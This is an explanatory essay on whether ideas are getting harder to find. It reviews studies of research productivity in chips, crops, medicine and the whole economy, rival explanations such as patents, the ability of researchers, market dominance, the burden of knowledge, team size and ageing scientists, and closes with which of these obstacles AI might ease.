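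Guzey and colleagues think TFP is useless as a measure of innovation. American TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16 percent and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. By the formula, research productivity was negative in that period, which would mean that Americans were losing technology they already had. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its income per person had doubled. TFP also barely counts free services such as Wikipedia.

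TFP is a bad guide to innovation in any one decade. But most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity comes from the rise in effort, and TFP would have had to grow by about 42 percent a year after 2000 to keep research productivity at its 1930s level. Even if TFP actually grew by 4 percent a year, four times the official figure, research productivity still fell about 10-fold. Errors in the early figures for effort may matter more, because those figures would leave out inventors who worked outside companies and laboratories in the 1930s.

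### Percentage gains or absolute gains

Bloom and colleagues count each improvement of a fixed percentage as one idea. Going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 is therefore as much progress as going from 1 billion to 2 billion, although the later doubling adds a million times as many transistors.

Guzey and colleagues redid the chip calculation with absolute gains. By their figures, chips were gaining transistors 1,155,546 times as fast in 2014 as in 1971. Dividing by the 18-fold rise in effort gives a 64,197-fold increase in research productivity. The same data can therefore show that chip research became 18 times less productive or about 64,000 times more productive, depending on how gains are measured.

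The choice between percentage growth and absolute gains matters much less for crops, drugs and the whole economy than for chips. Switching to absolute gains multiplies the final year's research productivity by the same factor as the technology has improved. Transistor numbers grew about a million-fold, far more than the research effort behind them. Corn yields only about doubled, so the 52-fold fall for corn seeds would become about 26-fold. TFP grew by about 1.5 percent a year, or roughly threefold between the 1930s and the 2000s, so the 41-fold fall would become about 14-fold. The drug figures already use a simple count, so they would not change. For companies, however, most of the decline would disappear, because the sales of the firms in the sample grew so fast.

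Research also gets harder much more slowly for chips than for the whole economy, relative to how much the technology improves. Bloom and colleagues measure this with β, the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of the technology. It is about 7 / 35, or 0.2, for chips, and 3.4 for the whole economy. At these values, each doubling of chip density raises the effort needed for the next doubling, at the same speed, by only about 15 percent, while each doubling of total factor productivity raises it about tenfold. Chip research became so much less productive because chip density doubled more than twenty times in 43 years.

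The case for percentages comes from economic growth. Living standards in the United States have grown by a fairly steady percentage for about 150 years, and Bloom and colleagues wanted to know whether a constant number of researchers could sustain that. They admit that their definition is a convenience, and that a more accurate title would have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They add, in a reply printed with the critique by Guzey and colleagues, that ideas have no natural unit. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark, since innovations unsurprisingly add less to people's well-being when they are already rich.

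Crawford gives an example in which the definition seems absurd. A company's sales double every year. One year it has five salespeople, who each sell $1 million, and the next year it has ten, who also sell $1 million each. By the economists' definition, "sales productivity" has halved, from 20 percent growth per person to 10 percent, though each salesperson sells as much as before.

But percentages suit research better than selling, because many people can use the same idea at once, while a salesperson's work brings in one customer's money. A method that makes every worker 1 percent more productive adds more output in a rich economy than in a poor one, even if it took the same effort to discover. Percentages are therefore a sensible unit for measuring what research does for growth, but a poor one for judging whether engineers have become less inventive, which is how many readers understand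 the title.

Guzey and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues change the unit between cases. They use absolute gains for life expectancy because it has risen in a straight line, but percentages for crop yields and TFP, which have also risen in roughly straight lines since 1950 or 1960. The inconsistency is real but has little effect on the medical results. American life expectancy rose by less than a tenth between 1975 and 2006, so using percentages would have changed the figures by less than a tenth too. Bloom and colleagues reply that if even straight-line progress requires rapidly growing research, steady percentage growth must be harder still.

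Guzey and colleagues calculate that the productivity of medical research rose 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006 if each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last. That assumption is close to what Bloom and colleagues set out to show. The calculation supports the view that researchers are producing as many ideas as before, but not that the same effort still extends life as much.

### How far the chip result could shrink

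Guzey and colleagues also question whether effort on chips really rose 18-fold. They show how four assumptions could remove the whole increase:

- Counting only semiconductor research reduces it from 18-fold to 8-fold, as Bloom and colleagues found themselves.
- If half of that research was on things like sensors and solar cells, and not on denser chips, it falls to 4-fold.
- If the best people left for software companies and the average researcher became a quarter as productive, it disappears.
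- If ageing companies made research twice as slow, the effort needed would have halved.

The second assumption is plausible. The data for 2014 attribute 102,000 effective researchers on Moore's Law to Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia, though all three pay other firms to make the chips they design. Under the first two assumptions, research productivity still fell 4-fold, or about 3.2 percent a year.

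The assumption about talent is harder to judge. Bloom and colleagues assume that pay reflects ability, but it often doesn't. Steve Wozniak, later a co-founder of Apple, earned $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only about 22 percent more than the average man with a degree. If chip companies lost people like him and hired many ordinary engineers instead, measured effort would rise faster than real effort. However, Guzey and colleagues extrapolated the fourfold loss from studies of mathematically gifted children, and they have no data on chip researchers' ability.

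Slow, bureaucratic companies could be one cause of a fall in research productivity, so they would not be evidence against it. The same is partly true of lost talent, since the industry would still be spending more for each doubling of chip density. Guzey and colleagues present the four steps as a hypothetical exercise and say it is extremely unlikely that the effort needed for each doubling stayed constant. Both sides therefore agree that the effort rose, but they disagree about how much and whether scarcer ideas were the reason.

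### Why harder ideas need not mean stagnation

Crawford accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that this does not by itself imply stagnation. Chip density kept doubling for four decades while research productivity collapsed, because the industry kept adding researchers. In the model that Bloom and colleagues use, long-run economic growth equals the growth rate of research effort divided by β. American research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year, so with β at 3.4 the model gives growth of about 1.3 percent a year, close to actual TFP growth. A country that keeps increasing its research effort at that pace can therefore keep growing even as ideas get harder to find.

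If research effort grew half as fast, though, long-run growth in the model would halve too. The number of researchers can't outgrow the population for ever, and Crawford acknowledges that slower population growth is a long-term concern. He adds that better tools, such as telescopes and software, can help people find ideas faster. Assessing whether AI can do more than earlier tools did requires growth models that include it.

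His argument also implies that the falling ratio cannot by itself explain why growth slowed around 1970, because ideas have presumably been getting harder to find for centuries. Something else must have changed, such as how fast ideas became harder to find, how fast research effort grew or how well institutions worked. Research productivity, like TFP, is a remainder, so anything that delays a discovery on its way from the laboratory to the market will lower it. Fort and co-authors, and Ekerdt and Wu, have since looked more closely at whether ideas have become scarcer or firms have become worse at turning them into growth.

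### What the figures can show about basic science

The chip and crop results concern applied research, so they don't show how much anyone learned about nature. The medical publications include laboratory science, but the outcome measured is still years of life saved.

Basic science affects these figures only indirectly. When chipmakers use a discovery from university physics without paying for the research, their own research looks more productive. If such discoveries had become rarer or less useful, research productivity in chips would have fallen even if the engineers' own work had not become harder. Bloom and colleagues know of no evidence that chipmakers benefited more from outside research in the 1970s than they do now, but they suggest that a decline in basic research spending may have reduced research productivity across the economy.

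The same decline in chips or drugs could therefore occur while basic science was thriving, if its discoveries were slow to reach industry. The economy-wide figures also can't show whether basic science is slowing, because a discovery about black holes or human origins may change what scientists understand without ever affecting productivity.

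## Whether ideas are harder to find or harder to turn into growth

Bloom and colleagues found that research effort had risen many times over while growth had not, and concluded that ideas were getting harder to find. Their ratio for the whole economy compares research effort with growth, the start and end of a long process. Several economists have since studied the steps in between, and most of them doubt that a shortage of ideas is the main problem.

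### The chain from research to growth

Research raises growth in stages. Companies and governments pay researchers, researchers have ideas, firms adopt some of them, and each adopted idea lets a firm produce more with the same labour and capital.

Suppose that in 1980 a country has 1,000 researchers who produce 100 useful ideas a year. Firms adopt 50 of these, and each adds 0.04 percentage points to growth, for a total of 2 percent. By 2020 the country has 2,000 researchers but still grows at 2 percent. Any of these could have happened:

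- The researchers still produce only 100 ideas, and firms adopt 50.
- The researchers produce 200 ideas, but firms still adopt only 50.
- Firms adopt 100 of the 200 ideas, but each adds half as much to growth.
- Firms adopt 100 ideas that each add as much as before, but something unrelated, such as an ageing workforce, takes 2 points off growth.

Research productivity has halved in every case, but only in the first have researchers found it harder to come up with ideas.

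In a 2025 essay for the magazine Asterisk, Karthik Tadepalli gives an example from farming. If breeders kept producing better seeds but farmers did not buy them, perhaps because trying a new seed is risky, yields would stall and the research would look like a failure.

This objection is stronger against economy-wide productivity and company sales, which depend on what happens after an invention, than against chip density, which is a property of the chip itself. Slow adoption by customers cannot easily explain why each doubling of density came to need 18 times as much research. New drugs, too, are counted at approval, before any doctor prescribes them.

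### Patents per dollar of research

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) use patents as a count of ideas, which lets them study how research leads to ideas separately from how ideas lead to growth. They linked patents to Census Bureau records of almost all private American employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021. The records show the same puzzle that Bloom and colleagues described, with research spending roughly tripling after inflation while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat.

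Patents per dollar of research nonetheless rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Earlier economists had found a decline, and Fort and colleagues also find one when they look only at companies listed on the stock market. But the share of American patents they could match to listed companies fell from 63 to 55 percent, and manufacturers' share fell from above 70 percent to 30 percent. Studies of listed companies or manufacturers therefore covered a shrinking part of American invention.

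Fort and colleagues also followed the same firms over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10 percent more on research got about 2.5 percent more patents. By 2012–2016, the same increase in spending came with about 4.6 percent more. These are correlations, and a firm that finds a promising technology may increase both its spending and its patenting. They reply that such lucky finds could produce the trend only if they had become more important over time, which would be odd if ideas were running out.

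Finally, they estimated how many patents the average firm produced after adjusting for its research. They did this in 18 ways, using different measures of patents and research, and found a clear long-term decline in only two. However, one of those two is the most direct comparison, between patents granted and research spending. Part of that decline is arithmetic, because if the estimated number of patents from each extra dollar rises and the total doesn't rise to match, the estimate of what firms produce regardless of spending has to fall.

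### From patents to growth

The link between patents and productivity also seems to have held up. At firms whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster between 1977 and 1982, and 3.7 points faster between 2012 and 2017.

Fort and colleagues then split the sales growth of patenting firms into the part that the firms' patents predict, the part that changes in employment predict, and everything else. The table gives percentage points over each five-year period. Rows may not add up because of rounding.

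| Period | Total sales growth | Patents | Employment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1982 | -5 | 1 | 9 | -15 |
| 1982–1987 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987–1992 | 27 | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| 1992–1997 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–2007 | 10 | 3 | -1 | 8 |
| 2007–2012 | -6 | 2 | -5 | -3 |
| 2012–2017 | 6 | 2 | 5 | -1 |
| Whole period | 70 | 19 | 26 | 25 |

Patents predict a little over a quarter of the growth, with no downward trend. The last column falls from 19 points around 1990 to below zero after 2007, which is why the paper's title says that growth, not ideas, is getting harder to find.

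But that column was lowest in 1977–1982, when the United States had two recessions. The peak around 1990 is also too high, partly because the Census Bureau began collecting sales data from financial firms in 1992. When Fort and colleagues use sales per worker instead, growth after allowing for patents ends the period about where it began. They therefore have evidence of a slowdown only since the 1990s, a period that includes the 2008 financial crisis. This cannot explain why productivity growth fell around 1970.

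They suspect that firms now gain less from each other's ideas, perhaps because large companies have become better at keeping rivals out. Firms might also gain less because new ideas are narrower and less useful to others, in which case the problem would be the ideas themselves. Some of the missing growth may have happened abroad, since the data cover only sales by American establishments and many firms now design products at home and make them elsewhere.

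### How both findings can be true

Patents per research dollar can rise even while research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, falls. If a firm with 100 patents adds 10 a year, its patent stock grows by 10 percent at first, but by only 5 percent once it has 200. Fort and colleagues relate a firm's growth to the percentage growth of its patent stock, so on their assumptions a steady flow of patents would bring less and less growth.

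In Paul Romer's model, a fixed number of researchers can sustain growth forever because each discovery makes the next one easier. The number of new ideas per researcher should therefore grow in proportion to the stock of ideas. A 1.5-fold rise over four decades would be enough to match that prediction only if the stock had grown by half or less.

Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that extra research raises the growth rate of ideas, but add that the country's total stock of patents has been growing faster, though with large swings. For research productivity to stay constant, the stock's growth rate would have had to rise in proportion to research effort. So the disagreement is partly the old one about whether to measure progress in percentages or absolute gains. Researchers may be producing at least as many ideas per dollar as before, but that alone wouldn't keep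 percentage growth steady.

### Whether patents can stand for ideas

Companies keep many inventions secret instead of patenting them. If these inventions matter most for growth and have become scarcer, patent counts would not show the decline.

Patenting habits may also have changed. If companies now file three patents where they once filed one, patents per dollar will rise without any increase in ideas. Fort and colleagues argue that if patents had come to represent less invention, the link between patents and growth would have weakened, and it did not. This is good evidence against a surge of worthless patents at some firms, but not against a rise in filings per invention at all of them. If every firm filed twice as many patents per invention, the firms with the most new inventions would still have the fastest-growing patent stocks, so the link could remain.

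Measures of patent quality give a better check. Per research dollar, citations by other firms within five years of each patent rose until the final decade and then levelled off. Fort and colleagues identify breakthrough patents from their wording, using the method of Kelly and co-authors. The number of these patents per dollar surged during the computer and internet boom and then fell, but remained above its starting level. Tadepalli reports that breakthroughs per dollar tripled, but he relied on a 2025 draft. Both measures stop in 2011.

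*Mega Firms and New Technological Trajectories in the U.S.* (Braguinsky, Choi and colleagues, 2025) also finds a recovery in patents that combine technologies for the first time. Such patents fell as a share of all applications until about 2000 and then rebounded, as did the very largest firms' share of them. Since 2001, the largest firms' novel patents have also spread more knowledge relative to those of other firms, which is some evidence against the suggestion that large companies are keeping their ideas to themselves.

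### The falling ability of researchers

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, accept that research productivity has fallen but attribute much of the fall to changes in who does research. The share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the most able people were already researchers, each expansion had to recruit people slightly less suited to the work. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017.

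They infer ability from pay. People who leave research for other jobs earn less than the researchers who stay, which suggests that those on the margin are less able than average. Researchers' pay has also become more unequal, as expected if the profession now takes in a wider range of people. The main cause is the expansion of college education. The share of graduates who do research has fallen.

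Bloom and colleagues tried to adjust for researchers' ability by dividing research spending by graduates' pay. But if the average graduate is less able than in 1960, each "effective researcher" also represents less ability, so the adjustment misses much of the decline in ability.

This loss lasts only while research takes a growing share of workers, which matters for long-run forecasts. In the growth model that Bloom and colleagues use, growth eventually settles at the population growth rate divided by β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

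If economists attribute the whole fall in research productivity to scarcer ideas, they overestimate β and predict too little growth. Accounting separately for the fall in researchers' average ability raises predicted growth 1.85-fold, from about 0.6 to about 1.1 percent a year. Since growth is inversely proportional to β, Ekerdt and Wu in effect attribute a little under half of the apparent increase in the difficulty of finding ideas to the changing mix of researchers. The rest of the increase remains, and both versions of the model predict that growth will eventually stop if the population stops growing.

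The 49 percent figure uses earnings to measure ability, and pay can become more unequal for other reasons, such as a few companies paying far more than the rest. But more direct evidence points in the same direction. In an appendix dated July 2026, Ekerdt and Wu compare two groups of young Americans first surveyed in 1979 and 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later group had lower scores on a standard aptitude test than those in the earlier group, while other workers showed no such shift. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s also received about 43 percent fewer citations early in their careers than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu caution that newcomers may simply need more experience than they used to, because there is more to learn.

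The drop in citations per inventor is consistent with the rise in citations per dollar that Fort and colleagues found. If less able researchers are paid less, a company can hire more of them for the same money, so output per person can fall without lowering output per dollar.

### Leading firms that stay in the lead

Other economists look for the cause in competition between firms. Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2021), in *Declining Industrial Disruption*, measured how often one of the top four companies in an industry by sales has dropped out of that group four years later. This has become much rarer since 2000. The gap between leaders and other firms in spending on in-house software widened at about the time this change happened, while the gaps in mergers, lobbying and research spending, which they also considered as causes, did not. Walmart and Amazon, for example, built systems for managing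 stock and deliveries that smaller rivals could not easily copy.

The timing limits how much this can explain. According to TPRI, the Boston University group that did the research, displacement rose for several decades after 1970, when productivity growth was already weak. A leading firm may also keep its place because it serves customers better, so low turnover does not by itself show that good ideas are being wasted.

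Bessen also co-wrote a study of manufacturing research whose results are hard to reconcile with the idea of comfortable incumbents. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) estimate that the return manufacturers earn on an extra dollar of research has doubled since the 1970s. A higher return should lead firms to invest more until it falls back. They think this hasn't happened because rivals now make firms' innovations obsolete sooner. Suppose a firm borrows at 5 percent and its innovations lose 15 percent of their value each year. It needs to earn 20 percent a year on its research to break even. If its innovations lose 35 percent a year, it needs to earn 40 percent.

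A firm's high returns can include sales taken from competitors, which add nothing to the economy as a whole. But a product usually becomes obsolete because someone has made a better one, so faster obsolescence should mean faster progress unless the improvements have become smaller. Smaller improvements are part of what people mean when they say ideas are getting harder to find.

### Tadepalli's case against the market

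Tadepalli combines several of these findings to argue that markets reward innovators less than they used to. He notes that, in the 2025 draft by Fort and colleagues, the stock-market value of the average patent fell even though breakthroughs per dollar rose.

Tadepalli also argues that the economy's productivity depends on which firms have the customers. Suppose one firm produces 200 units per worker and another 100, and the better firm employs 70 percent of the workers. Average output is 170 units per worker. If the better firm's share falls to 50 percent, the average drops to 150, even though neither firm has become less productive. He cites Decker and co-authors, who found that the typical firm's productivity had kept growing at its old rate while less productive firms gained market share. He also cites Akcigit and Ates, who trace the loss of dynamism mostly to lagging firms failing to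 catch up with leaders.

The shift in market share is the strongest part of Tadepalli's case, because it is hard to explain by a shortage of ideas. The fall in patent values is weaker evidence, because investors would also pay less for a patent if the invention were less useful or if rivals were likely to overtake it soon. Tadepalli admits he doesn't know why markets would have stopped rewarding better firms, and mentions market power, regulation and poor choices by investors as possibilities.

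### What each reading implies for policy

If ideas are getting harder to find, keeping growth steady takes ever more researchers, whether human or artificial. In the models built on this view, research subsidies can make a country richer but cannot permanently raise its growth rate.

If the problem is researchers' ability, paying for more posts will bring in weaker candidates. Ekerdt and Wu cite a study of Denmark, where an expansion of PhD places after 2002 coincided with a substantial drop in the average IQ of new students. The same study suggests that research subsidies work better alongside education subsidies.

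If markets are at fault, governments should do more to help new firms compete and to spread technology. Tadepalli wants people who study progress to give this more attention than peer review or science funding. Breaking up large companies may not be the answer, since Bessen and colleagues say that dominance built on better software is not a conventional antitrust problem. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* uses the work of Fort and colleagues (one of whom, Goldschlag, works at the group) to argue that if a lack of ideas is not what holds growth back, millions of artificial researchers would not automatically produce a boom.

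### What data could settle it

Crops would be a good first test of which explanation is right, because breeders try new varieties on experimental plots before farmers buy them. If yields had kept pace with research effort on the plots but not on farms, the problem would be adoption. If yields had fallen behind on the plots too, the research itself would have become less productive.

To tell whether ideas have become scarcer or researchers less able, economists would need data linking people's test scores to their later inventions. If inventors today achieve as much as earlier inventors with the same scores, ideas are no harder to find.

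The hardest thing to establish is why firms might be learning less from each other. Fort and colleagues propose tracing how one firm's patents affect the productivity of others, but a weaker effect could mean either that owners are guarding their ideas or that the ideas are of little use to other firms. Expired patents could help distinguish the two, since anyone may then use the invention. If other firms become more productive after a patent expires, the idea was useful to them and the patent had stopped them from using it.

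## Explanations for a slowdown in science

Firms may have become worse at turning ideas into growth, but research itself may also have become harder. The simplest explanation is that earlier scientists made the easy discoveries. Most other explanations concern how long scientists train, how many of them work together, how old they are, and what kind of work earns them jobs and grants.

### Exhaustion of the easier discoveries

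Karnofsky's *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"* compares innovation to mining. Miners dig out the ore nearest the surface first, so each later tonne takes more work. On this view, innovators deserve credit for reaching an idea sooner than somebody else would have, but not for the idea's whole value. A copy of Shakespeare born today would also achieve less than the original, and Karnofsky guesses that the copy's career would at best resemble that of the screenwriter Aaron Sorkin.

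Karnofsky looked for this pattern in *Where's Today's Beethoven?* by charting the most acclaimed scientists and artists from 1400 to 1950. The number of acclaimed scientists rose, even per head. A decline appears only when he divides by the "effective population", his estimate of how many people had enough education and health to have a realistic chance of doing top work. Literacy and university education spread so widely that almost any adjustment of this kind would produce a decline. The result therefore depends on a number that Karnofsky calls very hard to quantify. It also depends on the judgement of critics, and in *Reader reactions and update on "Where's Today's Beethoven"* he conceded that he had given too little weight to their bias towards the past.

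Karnofsky has a better argument, based on how output per potential innovator changed over time. In most fields, it peaked early and then declined steadily. If past cultures had simply been better at encouraging talent, output should have risen and fallen as cultures changed. The arts followed much the same pattern as science, although composers and novelists never depended on anything like the modern university. Karnofsky smoothed his data, which makes the declines look somewhat steadier than they were, but smoothing would not hide a long revival that exceeded the early peak, and he found few of those.

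Unlike ore, ideas provide material for new discoveries. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of this process, explains that innovation by combination should speed up over time. That fits the very long run but, according to the essay, does not seem to fit today's world. This may be because someone has to understand both ideas before combining them, and people have limited time to learn.

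### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones (2008) built a theory on this limit in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*. One person can hand a machine to another, but everyone is born with almost no knowledge and has to learn slowly. Isaac Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants, and Jones adds that one must first climb up their backs, a climb that gets longer as knowledge grows. Scientists can respond by studying longer, which leaves less time for research, or by learning a narrower subject, which forces them to work in teams.

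The invention of the microprocessor shows how narrow expertise makes teams necessary. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who was probably the only person in the world who knew how.

Using American patents from 1975 to 1999, Jones found that inventors were training for longer, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 areas of technology. He found inventors' ages by looking up their names and postcodes on a public website of birth dates. Among people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. To measure specialisation, he calculated how often inventors working alone switched to a different area of technology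 for their next patent, and found that this became steadily rarer.

*Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2010) found a similar shift among Nobel laureates and great inventors. The average age at which they did their celebrated work rose by six years over the twentieth century, and they did not make up for the late start by achieving more after middle age. If a scientist does good work until 50, for example, finishing training at 30 instead of 25 shortens their productive career by a fifth.

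One of Jones's results on patents does not fit the simplest version of this theory. He measured a field's depth by counting the earlier patents behind each new one (the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on). Inventors in deeper fields were more specialised and worked in larger teams, but they did not start any later. Jones's explanation is that people move between fields until they can expect about the same income in each, so nobody has a reason to study longer for one field than for another. Those who enter a deep field learn a narrower part of it instead. Over time, though, growing markets make inventions more valuable, so longer study becomes worthwhile in every field.

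Scientists may also start later for reasons unrelated to how much there is to learn. *Publish or Perish* (Yu, Marschke and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average age at which researchers won their first independent grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, rose from 37 in 1980 to 42 in 2007. Some of that delay may come from a longer wait for funding, though this matters less for inventors in companies, who don't apply for such grants. Progress can also make old knowledge unnecessary, as when chip designers no longer had to learn about vacuum tubes. Jones found birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he searched for, and those he found were not a random sample, although adjusting for the differences he could observe made little difference.

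In Jones's model, the burden of knowledge slows growth in much the same way as a shrinking supply of easy discoveries, so economy-wide figures can't show which of the two is causing a slowdown.

### Larger teams

If specialists have to work together, the growth of teams may change what science produces. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014 in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019). Small teams scored higher on the disruption index, while large teams tended to build on recent, popular work. Most of the difference remained when they compared the same person's work in teams of different sizes, so it isn't simply due to bolder people preferring small teams.

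Larger teams may produce less disruptive work because ten people and their funders are less likely to agree on an eccentric plan than one person is to think of it. But the task may determine the size of the team. A handful of theorists could predict the Higgs particle, while detecting it took thousands of people, who knew what to look for but had to build the difficult equipment needed to find it. Wu, Wang and Evans reported that differences in topic and research design explained only a small part of the pattern, which weakens this objection. However, broad topic categories can't capture every difference between projects.

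The finding also depends on the disputed disruption index. Judged by the age of the work they cite, large teams do not seem especially reliant on older research. Cui, Wu and Evans found in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* that fields with large teams, such as medicine, cite newer work than mathematics, where people more often work alone. The average patent team also grew by only 0.6 people in the period Jones studied, so team size probably explains little of any change in invention over those years.

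### Ageing scientists

Scientists are also getting older. Yu and colleagues report that the share of senior NIH investigators aged 56 or over nearly doubled in 16 years. In May 2026, Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Wu and Evans published a paper in Science on how age affects research. According to Steimer (2026), in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, they followed 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020, measuring each career from the first publication. Disruptive work became rarer as careers went on, but scientists became better at combining ideas that nobody had connected before.

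Older scientists also cite older work. The average paper a scientist cites gets about a month older with each year of their career, or more than three years older over a 40-year career, according to Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news site. The paper a scientist cites most often typically appeared two years before their own first paper. Cui and co-authors also studied research groups and compared preprints with the published papers, and found that senior scientists push younger ones towards older references, both as heads of laboratories and as reviewers.

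The result on disruption depends on how well the index measures it, and Larrègue and Gingras argue that the result shows only that younger researchers cite differently. But Nature News' *Young scientists lead the way on fresh ideas* (2015) describes an analysis of the wording of more than 20 million biomedical papers, which found that younger researchers were much more likely to work on innovative topics. Senior researchers were more likely to do so when supervising someone younger.

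Early deaths offer better evidence of cause. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely. After the deaths, their collaborators published far fewer papers. But *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* reports that innovation in the subfields rose, compared with similar scientists who kept working. An unexpected death is unlikely to depend on how many good ideas a subfield has left, so the rise probably resulted from the scientist's absence. The effect may have more to do with power than age, however, since these scientists died young and were unusually influential.

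Yu and colleagues show that earlier research on age and creativity gave mixed results because weaker scientists leave research, which can hide a decline among those who stay. Suppose one scientist's papers get 30 citations each early in a career and 20 each later, while another's get 10 each before that scientist gives up research. The average is 20 citations in both periods, so age seems to make no difference, even though citations per paper fell by a third for the scientist who stayed.

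A study of 5.6 million biomedical papers compared scientists with themselves at different career stages, so that weaker scientists leaving the field would not distort the results. It also accounted for roles, because the first author of a biomedical paper usually does the work and the last author usually runs the laboratory. Citations per paper rose and then fell over a career before these adjustments, but fell throughout after them. The youngest first authors received 19 more citations per paper than the oldest, a gap equal to 65 percent of the average. But scientists' best papers changed little with age, and the number of papers they published peaked 21 to 25 years into their careers. An older workforce may therefore harm science less than the fall in the average paper suggests. Moving grants to the young would also fund many of the weaker scientists who will later leave.

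*Scientists disrupt less but more persistently with career aging* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) suggests one benefit of experience. Among 206,130 scientists with careers of more than 40 years, the chance that a paper displaced earlier work and was not displaced in turn rose from about 1 percent at the start of a career to 2.2 percent in year 40, although it fell in mathematics and computer science. Reputation may explain some of the rise. Among equally disruptive papers, those by senior scientists received more citations, media attention and grants, which would help them last even if they were no better.

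Cui and co-authors also linked ageing to retirement rules. Until 1994, American universities could make professors retire at 70. They compared references in American and British papers and concluded that the end of this rule had caused American scientists to cite older work. Larrègue and Gingras object that the difference between the countries was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years. In a longer series, references were already getting older in both countries well before 1994, and the trend did not change that year. In Web of Science, the average reference between 1995 and 2024 was 10 years old in American papers and 9.9 in British ones. France, Germany and Switzerland still make professors retire, but none of them scores higher than the United States on the disruption index.

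The decline over individual careers could be real even without the retirement claim, but its effect on science as a whole is harder to judge. If the papers scientists cite get a month older with each year of their careers, a workforce with ten more years of experience would cite papers only ten months older. Cui and co-authors report that ideas age more than proportionally when a whole field ages, but in the earlier paper three of them acknowledged they could not identify the cause.

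### Incentives and funding

Scientists may also avoid new topics to protect their careers. Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen argued in *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives* (2020) that a new idea needs a long period of exploratory work before it is useful, and that this work attracts few citations. Over the previous five decades, citations had become the main way of judging scientists, which gave scientists a reason to prefer established topics.

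Scientists' need for citations could slow science down even if there are still plenty of ideas to find. Suppose a paper on an established topic reliably gets 20 citations, while a paper on a new one has a one-in-ten chance of getting 150 and otherwise gets none. The new topic brings an average of 15 citations, so a scientist who needs citations will avoid it, even if one success would open a field for hundreds of others. If most scientists choose this way, few new ideas are developed enough for other people to build on them.

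Competition for jobs has become intense in some fields. *The natural selection of bad science* cites figures showing that junior evolutionary biologists hired by the CNRS, France's national research organisation, in 2005 had an average of 12.5 publications, while those hired in 2013 had 22. These figures do not show that the biologists chose safer topics. The title of another study, *Researchers' Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, seems to contradict the idea that pressure has made scientists publish more. But the title and the CNRS figures could both be right if scientists now share more papers with co-authors, or if employers have become choosier.

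Funding decisions can end a scientist's career early. *Early-career setback and future career impact* compared scientists who narrowly won an early NIH grant with others who narrowly missed one. A near miss led to a 12.6 percent chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system within ten years. The two groups were presumably about equally good, so chance as well as ability affects who leaves. Scientists who could lose their careers over one rejected application have good reason to propose projects that are familiar to reviewers.

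Incentives in universities cannot easily explain the decline in research productivity in chips and seeds, where companies do much of the research and do not pay their engineers for citations. They also fit the timing poorly, because the average disruption score fell fastest in the first decades after 1945, mostly before citation counts became important.

Karnofsky doubts that academic life explains much even in science. He argues that more people than ever can afford to pursue their curiosity outside a university, but most breakthroughs still come from people with conventional credentials. This argument works well for mathematics, which needs little equipment, but less well for biology or particle physics, where even a rich amateur would struggle without a laboratory and a large staff.

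### Which obstacles AI could remove

Jones, Cui and Bhattacharya were explaining the behaviour of human scientists, so applying their work to AI requires inference. The burden of knowledge is the obstacle AI seems best suited to remove. Jones's theory depends on every new scientist having to learn from the beginning, but developers can copy a trained AI system, so it has to learn a subject only once. If it could also reason well across subjects, it could do the work of Hoff, Mazor and Faggin by itself, and research would need fewer specialists and smaller teams. But scientists learn many skills at the laboratory bench and never write them down, so reading everything would remove only part of the burden.

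AI could also help older scientists keep up with new work, though it would not stop reviewers from demanding citations to old papers they like. An AI system might itself be biased towards older ideas, because established ideas fill most of the literature it is trained on.

If the easy discoveries have already been made, AI can still add to the effort spent on the hard ones. Karnofsky names AI and growth in the number of potential innovators as the most likely ways to avoid stagnation, and he thinks advanced AI could cause "an explosion in innovation".

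AI could help by choosing better drugs and wheat varieties to test, or by replacing some tests with simulations, but it could not speed up the tests that are still necessary. A trial that counts deaths over five years takes five years, and a wheat breeder has to wait for the plants to ripen.

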